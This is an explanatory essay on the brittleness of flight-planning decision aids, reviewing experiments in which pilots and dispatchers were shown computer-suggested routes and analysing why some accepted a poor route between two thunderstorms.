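# Brittleness of decision aids when events fall outside their designed cases

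## What brittleness is and why a human check may not cure it

A decision aid is a computer system that proposes, checks or evaluates a course of action, which a person then decides on. *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Rayo, Smith and colleagues, 2017) lists aviation, ground transportation, energy and finance among the fields that keep introducing more powerful aids. An aid is brittle when it works well in the cases its designers had in mind but gives poor advice outside them. The usual protection is to give a person the final say. Much of the detailed evidence on how well this works comes from airline flight planning, where people and computers choose routes together.

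### What dispatchers and flight crews decide

Airline dispatchers work on the ground, planning flights before departure and following them until they land. In *Managing variability*, Munro and Mogford observed and interviewed 15 dispatchers, chief dispatchers and air traffic coordinators at three US airlines. They identified five main planning tasks: checking the weather, choosing a route, selecting alternates (airports where the flight can land if it cannot use its destination), reviewing official notices about hazards and restrictions, and calculating fuel. These tasks affect one another. A longer route around a storm requires more fuel, which adds weight and may put the aircraft over a structural limit or reduce the cargo it can carry. The plan must also leave at least 45 minutes of fuel in reserve at landing.

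Nearly every input is an estimate. Load planners send the dispatcher a predicted weight for the aircraft without fuel, and the final figure sometimes arrives only after the door has closed. Dispatchers at one airline added 1,000 pounds to that prediction to avoid recalculating after every small change, but the load planners had already added 1,000 pounds of their own. Dispatchers do this work while also following other flights. The finished package, called the dispatch release, is due 60 to 90 minutes before a domestic departure and 120 minutes before an international one. The captain then accepts it or asks for changes, often more fuel.

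US regulations give the pilot in command and the dispatcher equal standing. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. Under *Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the online federal code (eCFR), they may sign the release only if both believe the flight can go ahead safely.

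Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) point out in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* that crews rarely fly the original plan exactly, because storms move, tailwinds weaken, an airport closes or a passenger falls ill. Whoever changes the route in flight has to weigh safety, fuel, arrival time and comfort, and there is no agreed formula for doing so. In a report for NASA, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, the same research team (Smith, McCoy and colleagues) concede that it is unclear exactly how human planners make these trade-offs. They also distinguish hard constraints, such as a runway that is too short to land on, from soft ones, such as an altitude reserved for eastbound traffic, which a controller may let a westbound flight use when nobody is coming the other way. A programmer has to decide in advance which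 rules the software may bend.

### How an aid produces a route

An aid computes its route from a model of the world: a map of navigational fixes and the airways between them, forecast winds and weather, figures for how the aircraft burns fuel, and a set of constraints. An optimiser gives each leg of a possible route a cost and searches for the sequence of legs with the lowest total. In simplified form:

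cost of a leg = (price of fuel × fuel burned per hour + price of an hour) × distance ÷ ground speed

Ground speed is airspeed corrected for wind, so the calculated flight time depends directly on the wind forecast. At an airspeed of 450 knots, a leg of 500 nautical miles takes 60 minutes with a 50-knot tailwind and 75 minutes with a 50-knot headwind. If the forecast is wrong, the routes may be ranked incorrectly even though the arithmetic is correct. Smith and colleagues describe OPTIM, a 1983 program that minimised a fuller function of this kind, with terms for thrust, drag and weight. It chose the altitudes along a route that somebody else had to supply.

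Diverter, a 1990 rule-based system for choosing a new destination in flight, used if-then rules about aircraft performance, regulations and weather avoidance. For each possible diversion, it scored the runways, the airfield and the route separately, then combined the scores. It ranked the diversions by combined score and recommended the top one. The rules did not cover passenger connections. A pilot could change the weights of the existing factors but could not add a missing one to the comparison.

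Today's products search many more options. Jeppesen, which sells flight-planning software, describes an optimiser that varies the path over the ground, altitudes, speed and timing together, and continuously re-examines each plan. Skywise (2026) advertises a planner that computes several complete routes for the dispatcher to compare. The Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB), which has worked with Lufthansa Systems on a new optimiser, compares such software to car navigation, except that a plane cannot stop in midair if something goes wrong. A bigger search finds routes that are cheaper according to the model, but it does not account for anything the model leaves out.

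### Brittleness and its four sources

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, the engineer David Woods (2018) describes brittleness as "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system past its boundaries. A decision aid's boundaries enclose its competence envelope, the range of cases in which its model and methods give adequate answers. Designers can widen this envelope to handle disruptions that somebody has modelled well, which Woods calls robustness in slides on the FAA's website (2022). But a wider envelope still has an edge, and Woods argues that the edge is uncertain and moves over time, and that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. He bases this on case studies, including hospital emergency rooms and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, so it is an informed judgement rather than a measured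 rate.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, name four sources of brittleness in decision aids.

Designers may fail to anticipate a scenario. Suppose they built a flight-rerouting aid for storms, and a passenger has a heart attack. The best plan may now be to land at the nearest airport with a good hospital close by. But the aid has no information about hospitals, so it keeps offering the shortest storm-free route to the original destination.

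Designers may also oversimplify on purpose, because a fuller model would cost too much, take too long or need technology that doesn't yet exist. The experimental planner that Layton and colleagues built assumed that weather forecasts were correct. It could find a route that avoided every predicted storm cell, but it could not evaluate what would happen if a cell grew or drifted. The team knew this and wrote that there were no feasible methods for reasoning about such uncertain events.

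A designer who knows every rule in a system can still misjudge how the rules will work together. A scheme that scores runway, airfield facilities and route separately and then adds up the scores looks sensible for ordinary airports. But if an airport has an excellent route, excellent facilities and a barely adequate runway, the two high scores could put it at the top of the list, which nobody intended even though each rule worked as designed.

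The last source is faulty implementation, where the design is sound but the code departs from it. For example, a programming error could reverse the sign of the wind on routes that cross the 180th meridian. The aid would handle every domestic flight correctly, but on a Pacific crossing it would count headwinds as tailwinds and recommend the slowest route as the fastest.

These four problems differ in who could have prevented them. More testing may catch the reversed sign and perhaps the odd scoring, because a tester can compare the output with what the designer meant. Testing against the specification will not expose the missing hospital, because hospitals are not in it.

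### A wrong answer that looks like a right one

All four sources lead to situations beyond the aid's competence envelope. Such a situation is best called a case outside the design, whether or not the aid or its user detects it. Two other kinds of problem look similar in an accident report but need different remedies.

A dispatcher can tell when a decision aid has broken down because the screen freezes, the data link drops, or the program displays an error when it cannot find a route. The dispatcher can then turn to another method.

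A random error is an occasional wrong output inside the competence envelope, unrelated to any broken assumption, such as one caused by a single corrupted wind reading. Running the calculation again with fresh data will probably correct it. Over thousands of flights, an airline can estimate how often such errors occur and decide how much checking to do.

Rerunning a decision aid or using a second copy of the same software does not help with a case outside the design. Both return the same poor route because they contain the same assumption. Even if an aid has been right on 10,000 days of settled weather, its record doesn't show how it will do on a day of volatile storms. Woods similarly calls events at the boundary "a form of model surprise", which he distinguishes from how often events are expected to occur.

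The aid also gives no warning when a case falls outside its design. The planner in the 1994 study displayed fuel remaining on arrival to the pound and arrival time to the minute, and it computed both as though the forecast were certain. The figures for a route skirting an unstable storm would therefore look as exact as those for a route through clear sky, and the person reading the screen would see a complete answer with no sign of uncertainty. To give a warning, some part of the system would have to represent the assumption behind the answer and test it against events, and an aid that could do that would already handle a wider range of cases.

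### The human safeguard as an argument

Designers have known about brittleness for a long time, and their standard response is to leave the decision with a person. Smith, McCoy and Layton call this the typical "safety valve", in which someone stays "in the loop" and applies their own expertise before anything happens. This safeguard assumes that the person will notice when the aid's answer does not fit the situation, can produce a better plan, and can judge the aid's advice without being influenced by it.

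People can have the information they need to notice a misfit but fail to attend to it at the right moment. Smith, Layton and McCoy point out in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that flight crews have information the computer lacks, such as what they see through the windscreen and what other pilots report over the radio, which is a fair reason to expect them to notice. In the tracking software that Munro and Mogford saw, however, the only sign that an aircraft's predicted weight had changed was a new number in one cell of a spreadsheet averaging 27 columns per flight. Dispatchers took to copying the old value into a notes field so that they could spot the difference later, but they still had to remember to look. To test whether people notice a misfit, researchers need to present one without pointing it out, then record which displays people open and what they say aloud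 as they work. Field observation and accident investigations add evidence from real workloads.

Measuring people's ability to produce a better plan requires a different test, in which they plan the same difficult case without the aid's recommendation and are graded on the result. Expertise helps them, but the solution space, meaning all the plans a person could choose in a given case, may contain far more routes than anyone can examine by hand in the minutes available. Layton and colleagues write that people make errors too, so keeping them busy with the planning is not enough to keep bad plans out, and a design has to assume that both its designers and its users are fallible.

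Independence is the premise that people are least likely to state, and a small calculation shows how much rests on it. The chance that poor advice ends up as the chosen plan is

P(the aid's advice is poor) × P(the person accepts it, given that it is poor)

In an invented example, an aid gives poor advice in 2 cases out of 100, and a dispatcher working alone would choose the same poor plan in 1 of every 10 such cases. If seeing the advice doesn't change the dispatcher's judgement, poor advice gets through in 2 cases per 1,000. If seeing the advice first raises the acceptance rate to 5 in 10, poor advice gets through in 10 cases per 1,000, five times as often, even though the aid is no worse and the dispatcher is no less skilled. An airline that tested its software and its staff separately would miss this increase.

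Only a comparison can detect whether an aid's recommendation has influenced the person checking it. Researchers randomly assign people to versions of an aid that recommend early, on request or never, and keep the case and data the same. Smith, McCoy and Layton tested three designs of a flight-planning tool this way, with 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. They report that a recommendation early in a person's thinking can change how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives, and that a poor recommendation can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. More pilots chose a bad route with the version that suggested a route unprompted than with the version that had them sketch their own.

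The premises are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A pilot who accepts a bad route may have missed the storm because the suggested line on the map drew attention elsewhere, so noticing and independence failed together. Counting acceptances does not show whether this happened, so records of what people looked at are important.

Smith and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which people worked with an expert system on simulated stock purchases. As long as the users understood how the system reasoned, the pair did better when person and computer used different methods than when they used the same one. Buying simulated stocks is very different from rerouting an airliner, but the result fits the calculation above, which showed that a check is most useful when it does not share the weaknesses of the thing it checks. The two signatures on a dispatch release may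 not be independent in this way, since a captain who reviews the dispatcher's plan may be reading output from the software that produced it.

### Plans written in advance

A plan can be brittle whether a computer generates it on the spot or a designer writes it in advance. A play is a named, predefined plan template that an operator calls and automation carries out. Someone supervising several drones, for example, might call a play for searching an area and leave the flight paths to the software. A written procedure is also a predefined plan, but people carry out the steps. In both cases, a designer imagined a situation and fixed a response to it beforehand, so how well the response works depends on how closely the real situation matches the imagined one.

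Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, argues that airline cockpits now show brittleness at the level of the whole crew. Checklists come from past events, and pilots train to recognise a known situation and act, as they do after a bird strike on departure. He considers this very effective for known situations. But he worries that rigid automation, combined with crews whose training rewards compliance, performs very well in familiar situations and can fail catastrophically outside them. If he is right, a human check may fail even when the person is attentive, because the person who should notice the misfit has learned to see situations through the same set of prepared cases. However, he supports the argument with accidents, a selected sample that gives little evidence of how often crews met something unscripted and coped.

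Prepared plans are still necessary. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that nobody fully anticipates the circumstances of an action, so plans are only a weak resource for what people actually do. Smith and colleagues partly agree, but they note that aircraft move fast and pilots may have little time to think, so pilots must have contingency plans ready before takeoff.

Procedures and plays differ in how easily a person can depart from them when they fit the situation poorly. A pilot working through a checklist can stop at a line that makes no sense and do something else. An operator who has called a play has handed the steps to automation, and if the software offers no way to alter them, the operator must either accept a badly fitting play or do the task by hand. Experimenters have built situations in which no play exists or the available ones fit badly, to see which option operators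 choose and what problems the choice causes.

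## Thirty pilots and a poor computer-suggested route

Layton and colleagues tested human judgment as a safeguard by giving 30 airline pilots the same four in-flight problems and varying how much of the planning the computer did. For one problem, they deliberately chose weather that would lead the computer to suggest a bad route. The experiment is small and more than thirty years old, but it is valuable for its detailed records of how pilots with thousands of flight hours arrived at a route that several of them later judged to be a mistake.

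### The tool and its three versions

The team built software called the Flight-Planning Test Bed, which ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. It simulated the fuel use and speeds of a Boeing 757 so that its figures would not conflict with what pilots expected (Smith and McCoy, 1991, *Enroute Flight Planning*). The left screen showed the aircraft and the planned routes on a map of the United States. Pilots could overlay storm radar, fronts, cloud, winds at several altitudes, and navigational fixes with the jet routes that join them. Each weather overlay had a current version and a forecast for one hour ahead. The right screen showed a log of one route, with a one-word summary of the worst turbulence on each leg. Below the log, the pilot could compare arrival time, flight time, distance and remaining fuel for up to four routes.

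All 30 pilots had these displays. What varied was how a new route got onto the map.

Ten pilots had the sketching-only version. They proposed a route by clicking on one fix after another, and the computer worked out the altitudes, times and fuel. They could join two fixes only if a jet route ran between them, which was slightly restrictive because a real crew can ask a controller for a direct course.

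Another ten pilots could also sketch routes, and they could set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route to a chosen destination within those limits.

The last ten pilots had all of these tools plus an automatic suggestion. When a case loaded, their map already showed a route, which the software had always computed using the strictest limits: no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination. Smith and colleagues report that the experimenter, reading from a script, gave no assurance that the suggestion was good, and told these pilots only that the orange line was the computer's suggested alternative and that they could accept it, keep the original plan or develop their own.

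The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially (range 1,200 to 28,000). The team assigned them to the versions at random and paid each for a three-hour session, about half of it training. Everyone worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud, while a video camera recorded them and the computer logged every action and its time. Afterwards, the experimenter asked each pilot to assess the full range of possible routes for every case, including any he had not considered. This debriefing helps separate pilots who could not recognise a bad route from those who could but chose it anyway.

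Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between performance and flying hours, type of flying or experience with computers. With ten pilots per version, only a strong relationship would have shown up.

### Two storms and two sound suggestions

Case 1 was a flight from Portland, Oregon, to Northbrook, near Chicago. The dispatcher had sent it south to avoid a front, but the front had also moved south, and a solid line of thunderstorms now lay across the route. The storm tops reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so it could not fly over them. Forecasters expected the one gap in the line to close. All 30 pilots went north, which was also more direct than the original plan.

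The computer's route passed fairly close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots with routes on request took that route, as did nine of the ten with the automatic suggestion. Only two of the ten sketchers drew it, while six drew a path further north. Layton and colleagues used a chi-square test to compare the counts with those expected if the version made no difference, and they report a probability below 0.004. Our exact test of the sketching group against the automatic group alone gives about 0.005, so chance is a poor explanation for this result.

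The think-aloud records suggest why the sketchers kept their distance from the storm. A sketcher had to build his route one leg at a time. At a fix in South Dakota, he had to decide whether to turn towards Sioux Falls and the destination or continue east towards Redwood Falls in Minnesota. To decide, he displayed the jet routes, zoomed in, and saw that the Sioux Falls leg passed close to the forecast storm. Sketchers then began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and one talked about the system moving further north and new thunderstorms starting to pop up. They chose the Redwood Falls leg, which stayed further from the storm.

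Most pilots who received a computed route never faced that decision. Eighteen of the 20 looked at the finished line on the national map, often without displaying the jet routes, and judged that it looked fine. One asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, saw that the result was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and accepted it without saying anything about whether the storm might move.

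All the pilots had the same weather data and knew from their work that storms move unpredictably. According to Layton and colleagues, sketching helped because choosing the next leg prompted pilots to use that knowledge. Records of which displays the pilots opened give this explanation some support. All ten sketchers displayed the jet routes, compared with five in the automatic group. But nine of the ten pilots who could request routes also displayed the jet routes, and nine of that group still took the tighter route. Displaying the jet routes was evidently not enough; pilots also needed a reason to choose between them.

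The think-aloud evidence has a weakness. Drawing a route takes longer than accepting one, so pilots who sketched a route had more time to mention the forecast. A pilot who accepted a route without comment may have thought about the storm's movement too.

Case 1 also gives no evidence that the computed routes did harm. Layton and colleagues consider both the tighter and the wider paths reasonable. Two of the pilots who sketched routes by hand left the original route at a later fix than they should have and would have burned more fuel. The many possible routes made the best turning point hard to find by hand, but the software found it at once.

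The researchers themselves missed the problem in Case 1, although they had designed the case, knew the software's weakness and were looking for its effects. Before the experiment, they predicted in general terms that a suggested route would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast. They did not notice that this applied to Case 1, and they accepted the suggested route. They admit that they made the same oversight as the pilots in the automatic group.

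In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, met another solid line of storms eight minutes after takeoff. The pilot could detour north or south, and the two detours were nearly equal in length. The southern cell looked smaller, which made that side attractive, but the winds favored the northern route, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south.

All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as did nine of the ten who could request routes. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, four went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three of the ten never opened the wind display. One pilot in this group drew a southern route, checked it for turbulence, found none and accepted it without drawing another. Layton and colleagues found that some pilots could not read wind strength or direction from the charts.

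Exploring more routes did not reliably protect the sketchers. Eight of the ten drew routes on both sides of the storm, so at least two of the four who chose a southern route had also drawn a northern one.

The pilots with routes on request looked at less information than the sketchers but did better. Only three of them opened the wind display, compared with seven sketchers. The software found the efficient route for them, so their incomplete checking did no harm. The paper reports a chi-square probability just under 0.044 for the difference in direction, but that test is unreliable when so few people choose one of the options. We calculated a probability of about 0.09 using an exact test across the three groups. The missed headwinds make the result plausible, but the statistical evidence is weaker than in Case 1.

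### A clear path between two storm cells

In Case 3, the computer suggested a poor route. The flight had left Cheyenne, Wyoming, two minutes earlier for San Antonio, Texas. Storm cells were scattered across a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest was directly on the planned path. The forecast showed the cells moving north and slightly east, and merging. The weather was realistic because the team based it on data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

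The suggestion was poor because the planner treated the forecast as certain. With the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, it could use only airways that were completely clear in the forecast. This ruled out a western route with some light weather. The shortest remaining route ran east through Amarillo and Wichita Falls, between two large, severe thunderstorms.

The path was clear on the forecast map, but summer storms in Texas are known for changing quickly, and the two cells could have grown and merged. The route also passed extremely close to the predicted position of an intense cell. The software could not count this against the route, because a leg beside an intense storm met the limits just as a leg in clear sky did.

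An invented example shows how much the missing term matters. Suppose the forecast leaves a 40-mile gap between two storms, and the route runs down the middle, 20 miles from each. If both storms spread 10 miles further into the gap than predicted, the clearance falls to 10 miles. If they spread 20 miles further, the gap closes. The planner suggests the same route in each case because it computes the route only once, from the forecast.

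The same software suggested the better, western route when a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation. Requiring the smoothest possible flight produced the more dangerous plan. The automatic version always applied that requirement, before the pilot had looked at the weather.

Pilots who received routes on request had to set the limits on turbulence and precipitation themselves, and their first choice affected which route they had to judge. One pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, as he had in the first two cases. He received the western route and accepted it after a brief look at the weather. Another allowed neither and received the eastern route. After studying the weather further, he sketched his own western route, raised the altitude of a late leg to get above some turbulence, and chose that route. His choice shows that a pilot could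 reject the bad suggestion with the tools provided.

One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, along with three of the ten pilots with routes on request and four of the ten with the automatic suggestion. The experimenters considered the route poor, and Smith and McCoy report that the four pilots in the automatic group who chose it also concluded in the debriefing that it was a very poor choice.

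Smith and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but the counts were 4 pilots in 10 against 1 in 10, a difference of three people. Layton and colleagues report significance tests for the routes chosen in Cases 1 and 2 but none for those in Case 3. By our calculation, a two-sided Fisher exact test of the Case 3 counts gives a probability of about 0.30. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in roughly three experiments out of ten. The team had predicted the direction of the effect, which could justify a one-sided test, but that still gives about 0.15. An experiment would need roughly 32 pilots per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 40%.

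A further problem is that the count for routes on request changed between reports. In December 1991, with data collection nearly complete, Smith and McCoy reported that none of the nine pilots tested with that version had chosen the eastern route. The published figure is three of ten. One extra pilot cannot account for the change, so the team must have reclassified some routes or corrected an error, which the 1994 paper does not mention. The count for the automatic group was four of ten in both reports, so the comparison between that group and the sketchers is more reliable than the progression from one to three to four.

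The fixed order of cases may also have contributed. Pilots in the automatic group reached Case 3 after seeing two sound suggestions, which could have made them more willing to accept another. They could also have been tired, or better at using the tool. Separating these effects would require varying the order. The order is at least realistic, since an aid in airline use would usually have given good advice repeatedly before it failed.

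Case 4 came too late to affect those choices, and the version of the tool had no clear effect on the routes pilots chose in it. The flight was from Albuquerque to New Orleans, with a single storm near Dallas, and the computer suggested passing north of it. Going south used 368 pounds more fuel, about 2%, and took three minutes longer, but the storm was drifting north-east and pilots normally try to pass upwind of a storm. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups. Layton and colleagues suggest that the version mattered less because there were far fewer plausible routes. A third of all the pilots went south, accepting the extra fuel and time to stay farther from the storm, and there was no objective way to call either choice wrong.

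Case 3 is therefore the only case outside the design, and it involves one broken assumption in one patch of weather. It gives no direct evidence about how pilots would respond to an aid that had left out a hospital or reversed the sign of the wind. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, which added no new kinds of failure.

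### How pilots compared routes and still chose badly

The records show that most pilots in the automatic group looked at more than the computer's suggestion, so a failure to look further does not explain the Case 3 result for most of them. Layton and colleagues counted how many pilots worked out routes of more than one class, such as one on each side of a storm.

| Pilots who worked out more than one class of route (of 10) | Sketching only | Routes on request | Automatic suggestion |
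|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 1, no pilot with a suggested route tried the other side of the storm. In Case 3, nine of the ten in the automatic group tried more than one class of route, nearly twice as many as among the sketchers. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.022) and went against the team's general prediction that an automatic suggestion would reduce exploration.

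The comparison favours the automatic group, however. In Case 1, the team scored pilots who only accepted the suggestion as having explored one class, so the suggestion apparently counted. A pilot in the automatic group therefore needed only one more route to qualify, while a sketcher had to draw two. The figures do not show that a suggestion makes people explore harder, although they do show that at least three of the four pilots who chose the eastern route had worked out some alternative to it.

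One pilot in the automatic group compared the suggested eastern route with the original plan before opening any weather display. He then looked at the weather and sketched a western route through Amarillo towards Roswell, New Mexico. The display predicted moderate turbulence on that route, up to 29,000 feet, for the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the eastern route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one.

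Several others in the group did much the same. They generated a western route, by sketching or by relaxing the limits, and dropped it when they saw the turbulence. They saw no other plausible option, so they returned to the suggestion already on the map. Layton and colleagues relate this to elimination by aspects, a strategy the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972, in which a person rules out an option because it fails on a single criterion. The strategy saves effort and works well enough when the criterion is decisive. Here, the pilots rejected the western route over moderate turbulence late in the flight without weighing that against the danger of flying between two severe storms on the eastern route. They had stopped considering the western route before they examined the eastern one closely.

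The choice of criterion also biased the comparison. The software had selected the eastern route because it had no predicted turbulence, so checking it for predicted turbulence was bound to be reassuring. Both the advice and the check relied on the same forecast, so the check was not independent. The western route's fault appeared on the screen as a single word, but the eastern route's did not appear at all, since it depended on the forecast being wrong. A pilot who carefully checked both routes on that display would find a reason to reject the better one.

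The western route's problem may also have been fixable. The pilot who raised the altitude of a late leg did so to escape moderate turbulence, and the aircraft could fly 4,000 feet above the turbulence on the western route. A pilot who had already dismissed that route had no reason to look for such a fix.

Overreliance, or accepting an aid's output more often than its quality warrants, fairly describes the result in the automatic group, but Layton and colleagues object to using it as an explanation. They call the label shallow because it doesn't explain what the pilots were doing and gives designers little guidance on what to change. A pilot who accepts a route without examining it and a pilot who compares two routes on a misleading criterion both choose the eastern route. A warning to trust the computer less might help the first pilot, but the second has already looked for an alternative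 and needs a reason to doubt both routes equally.

The pilots also had the relevant knowledge. Smith and McCoy quote one who asked aloud where the forecast had come from and how reliable it was. The debriefing suggests the same, since pilots changed their minds and recognised the better route when an experimenter showed them the possibilities. But a debriefing is an easier test than the task, because the experimenter asks about each route in turn, and the question may hint that something was wrong with the answer.

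The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without a suggestion from the computer. He was the same pilot who had accepted his first southern route in Case 2 without checking the winds. At Pueblo, Colorado, he considered going on to Tucumcari or Amarillo, and picked Amarillo because it was further from a storm. From Amarillo he considered Wichita Falls, Abilene and Tucumcari, and picked Wichita Falls. He had a reason for each decision, but he never considered whether going east was better than going west, and his route took him between the two severe cells.

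He had also used the wrong map. The storms south of Pueblo that helped turn him east appeared in the one-hour forecast but not in the current weather, which mattered for a leg so early in the flight. Some other pilots made the same mistake and seemed unaware of which display they had open. In the debriefing, he too said the western route was clearly better.

Drawing one leg at a time therefore had opposite effects in the two cases. It directed pilots' attention to a storm that might move in Case 1, but kept this pilot focused on the next fix rather than the whole route in Case 3.

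The other nine sketchers avoided the gap between the storms, but some had trouble finding a good way around. One made six attempts before drawing the route he chose, and another made six and picked one of them. A third considered flying over the weather, gave up when he saw that its tops reached 43,000 feet, and tried a western path that would have left little fuel on arrival. He settled on a route much further west than the computer's, noting that it burned more fuel but kept Albuquerque, El Paso and Dallas available for landing.

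One pilot who sketched his route went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route required. He was one of the nine who avoided the computer's poor suggestion, so the figure of one bad choice in ten understates how poor a sketched route could be. His plan stayed clear of the storms but left less fuel for a delay at the destination or a second diversion.

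## The same test with dispatchers, and rival explanations

The research team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a NASA report from January 1993, describes the two experiments as identical except for the participants. The change of participants matters because dispatchers plan routes every day, while a pilot does so occasionally and for one aircraft.

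Dispatchers also have different habits from pilots. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weather Avoidance using Route Optimization* (Dorneich, Olofinboba and colleagues, 2002) describes how dispatchers at many major airlines choose from a stored set of "company routes". In bad weather they typically take the first one that avoids the hazard, with little regard for fuel or time. If none is suitable, a specialist usually builds a new route. Dispatchers used to choosing from a list might accept a ready-made suggestion more easily than pilots would, or they might be suspicious of it because they have seen many unsuitable routes.

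### What the dispatchers add to the evidence

The team asked when computer suggestions improve or worsen dispatchers' planning, and how they change the thinking behind it. It also asked how useful the graphical displays were, and how well dispatchers recognise when they need a new plan and find a good one. The report's abstract lists these questions but not the answers.

The joint analysis by Smith, McCoy and Layton covers the dispatchers and the 30 pilots together. Its abstract does not separate the two groups or give counts by version or case, so it supports a general conclusion about how early recommendations affect both groups combined, but not a claim that dispatchers were more or less susceptible than pilots.

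If the team divided the 27 dispatchers evenly, nine used each version. If one dispatcher in the sketching group chose the poor route in Case 3, six of the nine with the automatic suggestion would have had to choose it for a two-sided exact test to give a p-value just below the usual 0.05 threshold. If the dispatchers had instead behaved much like the pilots, with one poor choice in the sketching group and four in the automatic suggestion group, the combined counts would be 2 of 19 and 8 of 19. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for those counts, compared with 0.30 for the pilots alone. A repeat of this size could make a real effect considerably more believable but could not measure it precisely.

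### Changing the assessment as well as the choice

The main conclusion of Smith, McCoy and Layton's joint paper is that an early recommendation influences two stages of a decision, situation assessment and the comparison of possible plans. Situation assessment is a person's understanding of what is happening, including where the storm is going, how far to trust the forecast, and which problems matter.

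The evidence for this has to come from what people look at and say while they work, not from counts of chosen routes, because a person may understand the danger and still pick the wrong route. In Case 1, the clearest example among the pilots, those drawing their own routes began to ask what would happen if the storm moved, while most of those with a computed route looked at the finished line and accepted it. Both routes were reasonable, so the suggestion could have changed how pilots thought about the weather without leading any of them to a bad choice. An airline that looked only at outcomes would have seen nothing wrong until a case like the third one occurred.

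The distinction also affects which remedy to choose. A final instruction to check the computer's route comes too late if the suggestion has already shaped how the person understands the situation.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the cause lies in the person. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines automation bias as an individual's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. CSET also says that successful deployment depends on a complex interdependence between systems and their operators, so it does not blame users alone. If such a tendency is the cause, whether it is a lasting trait or a current attitude, the same people should accept poor advice from one case to the next, people who trust computers more should accept it more often, and lowering that trust should reduce the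 problem.

The study of pilots tested little of this. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the automatic group contained more trusting pilots, although with ten in a group it could have happened. Layton and colleagues compared performance with the pilots' experience, but not with their trust in computers. The results count against a tendency that works the same way in every case. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group took the computer's route in Case 1, but only four of them took it in Case 3. A defender of the explanation could answer that the tendency sets how bad a route must look before a person rejects it. That is a fair reply, but then whatever made the route look good or bad explains most of the result.

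An attitude could also build up during the session. If so, we would expect people to accept a poor route more often late in the series than early. The study could not test this because it presented the cases in a fixed order.

Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first plan they see and adjust it too little. If this is the cause, the source of the plan should not matter, so a poor route from a colleague, a company list or their own first sketch should have a similar effect. Late suggestions should also do less harm than early ones, and the alternatives people consider should resemble the first plan.

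The prediction about alternatives did badly in Case 3, where nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one class of route. Yet several of them returned to the computer's suggestion after finding a fault in another route, as they would if the suggestion had anchored their comparison. In Case 2, one pilot accepted his own first route without checking the winds, which suggests that the anchor need not come from a computer.

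The effect of when a suggestion appears remains largely untested. Three pilots who requested routes chose the poor one, as did four who received it automatically, so the published counts are almost no evidence that unprompted suggestions were worse. But the pilots who could request routes chose when to ask, and some asked before they had studied the weather. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive the suggestion either before they see the weather or after they have written down their own assessment of it.

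The remaining explanation is that the interface determines which data people examine. Someone drawing a route has to consider each leg, while someone shown a finished route is more likely to glance at the whole map. If so, the same poor suggestion would do less harm on a screen that made its weakness visible, for example by showing the distance to the nearest storm or the range of places the storm might reach. People given no suggestion would also make mistakes wherever the display hid information.

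The records support part of this. In Case 3, pilots rejected the better route because of a turbulence warning shown on the screen, and accepted a route whose danger was not shown anywhere. Smith and colleagues wrote that a complete description of the planning problem would include measures of uncertainty about the weather forecast as well as the best guess, but the planner used only the best guess.

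Opening the right display was not enough, as the use of the jet-route map in Case 1 showed. All three versions had the same weather displays, so a figure missing from the screen cannot by itself explain a difference between the versions. The explanation has to include how people put the route together, which led them to look at the same data with different questions in mind.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving everyone the same poor route at the same moment and changing only its stated source. If people accept it from a computer but not from a colleague, an attitude towards automation is probably responsible. If they accept it equally from both, anchoring becomes more likely. Showing half of each group a display of forecast uncertainty would also test the interface explanation. The flight-planning experiment simultaneously changed the route's source, when it appeared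 and the work needed to produce it, so its results fit a mixture of anchoring and attention better than either alone.

### Whether "overreliance" explains anything

Layton and colleagues had already called overreliance a shallow explanation in 1994. Smith's 2018 chapter *Making brittle technologies useful*, listed in his *Personal favorites from our work at OSU*, extends this criticism to "compliance", meaning that a person does what the aid advises. Smith argues that such labels are not enough to understand how brittle technology affects performance, which requires examining how the task, its surroundings and the tool's design together affect the user's thinking. For this purpose, the chapter outlines models of attention, perception, memory and problem-solving, and considers designs that would support each.

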